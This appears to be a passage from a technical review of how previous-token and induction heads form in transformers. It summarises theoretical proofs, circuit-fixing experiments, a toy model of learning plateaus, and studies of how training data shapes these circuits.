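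"How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent" proves that the gradient of the first layer's attention matrix reflects how much information each earlier token carries about the current one. In a Markov chain, this information stays the same or decreases with distance. Suppose a chain has two possible tokens, and each token repeats the one before it with 90% probability. The paper's measure, χ² mutual information, is then 0.64 at offset 1, 0.41 at offset 2 and 0.26 at offset 3. The gradient therefore favours the previous token from the start of training, even though all earlier tokens carry some information.

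The theorem covers a simplified two-layer, attention-only model in which each layer writes its output to its own dimensions and each position has its own dimension. It also assumes that sequences are much longer than the number of possible tokens. In experiments with one head per layer, the first layer's attention weights came to match each of several patterns of parents. In one pattern, tokens formed separate pairs, and the second token of each pair depended on the first. The model linked the tokens within each pair but did not learn to attend to the previous token everywhere.

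Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for rotary encoding. Their prompts alternate between inputs and answers that follow a hidden linear rule. Each prompt ends with an input that has appeared before, so a two-layer model can find the right answer by induction. The first layer learns to give almost all its attention to the previous token, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a prompt of N tokens.

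This proof also rests on strong assumptions. All token embeddings share a component, and the first layer's queries and keys can use only that component. The sum of the cosines of the rotary frequencies must peak sharply at one offset and be nearly flat elsewhere. Training changes only the two query matrices, first the first layer's and then the second's.

Because of the two-stage schedule, the theorem can't show that previous-token heads naturally form before induction heads. The order also appears to be the opposite of what Bietti and colleagues found. However, the second layer in Cheng and colleagues' model starts with weights that already weakly favour matching tokens. In both accounts, some matching exists before the previous-token head forms, so the head's output has an immediate use.

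In this proof, the head forms at offset 1 because each answer in the training data comes right after its input. Cheng and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, a head would form at offset 5 if each answer came five places after its input.

### Fixing part of the circuit during training

If previous-token attention were the main obstacle to induction, supplying it from the start should remove most of the delay. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this in two-layer attention-only models in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each sequence had two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label.

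The models first learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with a single induction head, holding parts of the circuit at their ideal behaviour throughout.

| Parts fixed from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
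| Previous-token attention | Similar plateau and drop |
| Previous-token attention and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The whole matching process, including the previous-token head | Smooth decline |
| The previous-token head and copying the label to the output | Nearly smooth decline |

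A perfect attention pattern alone therefore made little difference. Fixing what the head copied as well helped much more, but this version also kept the copied information separate from everything else in the residual stream, which may explain part of the gain. Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token head, the induction head's matching, and the copying of the label to the output have to develop together.

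A simplified version of their toy model shows why this causes a plateau. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². The gradient with respect to a has size bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. Fixing c at 1 raises it to about 0.1, and fixing both b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9. Each part grows slowly while the others are weak, and then all three speed up together.

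The result may understate how hard it is to form a previous-token head in a language model. These sequences had only five tokens, and the labels were always in the same places. The head only had to attend from each label to the image before it. Attention from an image to the label before it, which the task didn't require, did not form reliably. Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys, which supply previous-token information directly, made two-layer language models improve earlier in training.

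The task is also set up so that a previous-token head is useless without an induction head. In ordinary text, it could help predict trigrams and words split across tokens before any induction head exists, so it might be able to form before the other two parts.

### How the training data matters

The training data can determine whether positional heads form at all. Urrutia and colleagues trained the same 12-layer design on a number task and a letter task, both of which require up to four jumps back through the sequence. On the number task, positional heads appeared one after another, and the model learned to make one jump, then two, three and four. On the letter task, only symbolic heads formed, and the model learned all four lengths at almost the same time. The positional heads attended a variable number of places back, so they weren't ordinary previous-token heads.

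Data can also make a previous-token head unnecessary. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that the variety of distances between triggers in the training data influences whether a model learns an induction head or a shortcut. For example, if a trigger always reappeared ten places after its first occurrence, the right answer would always be nine places back. A single head attending nine places back could then copy the answer without information from a previous-token head, but this shortcut would fail if the distance changed.

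Tokens in ordinary text repeat at many distances, but a repeated token is not always followed by the same token as before. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore distinguishes the frequency of repetition from its reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context, and reliability is the share of those repeats in which the next token is the same as before. In "D urs ley met D urs ley again", three of the eight tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 3/8. The same token follows "D" and "urs" both times, but not "ley", so the reliability is 2/3. The paper's starting hypothesis is that induction heads need repeated pairs to form. If reliability were very low, labelling each token with the one before it would help induction little, however often single tokens recurred.

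*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the induction heads in Pythia-14M to individual training samples and finds that a small share of samples has a disproportionate influence. The most influential samples were largely the same for different induction heads and were spread evenly through training. Yet induction scores still rose noticeably when a random 95% of samples were prevented from changing the weights. Influential samples therefore seem common enough that a model doesn't depend on any particular set of them.

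The type of variety also affects which part of the circuit forms slowly. Singh and colleagues found that more image classes delayed the induction head's matching, while more labels delayed the copying to the output. Bietti and colleagues found that induction took longer to learn when there were fewer triggers, or when the triggers were rare or changed between sequences.

After the circuit has formed, a modest change in the training data may have little effect on it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed the 124-million-parameter model as its training switched from one collection of English web text to another. After 8,000 more steps, the same five heads still passed the threshold for induction.

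Most of this work on training data measures induction heads, so it can't show whether previous-token heads in language models form mainly for induction or for predicting n-grams. One could test this by training a model on text in which no pair of tokens repeats within a context, then measuring each head's attention at offset 1. If sharp previous-token heads still formed, induction would not be necessary for them to form.
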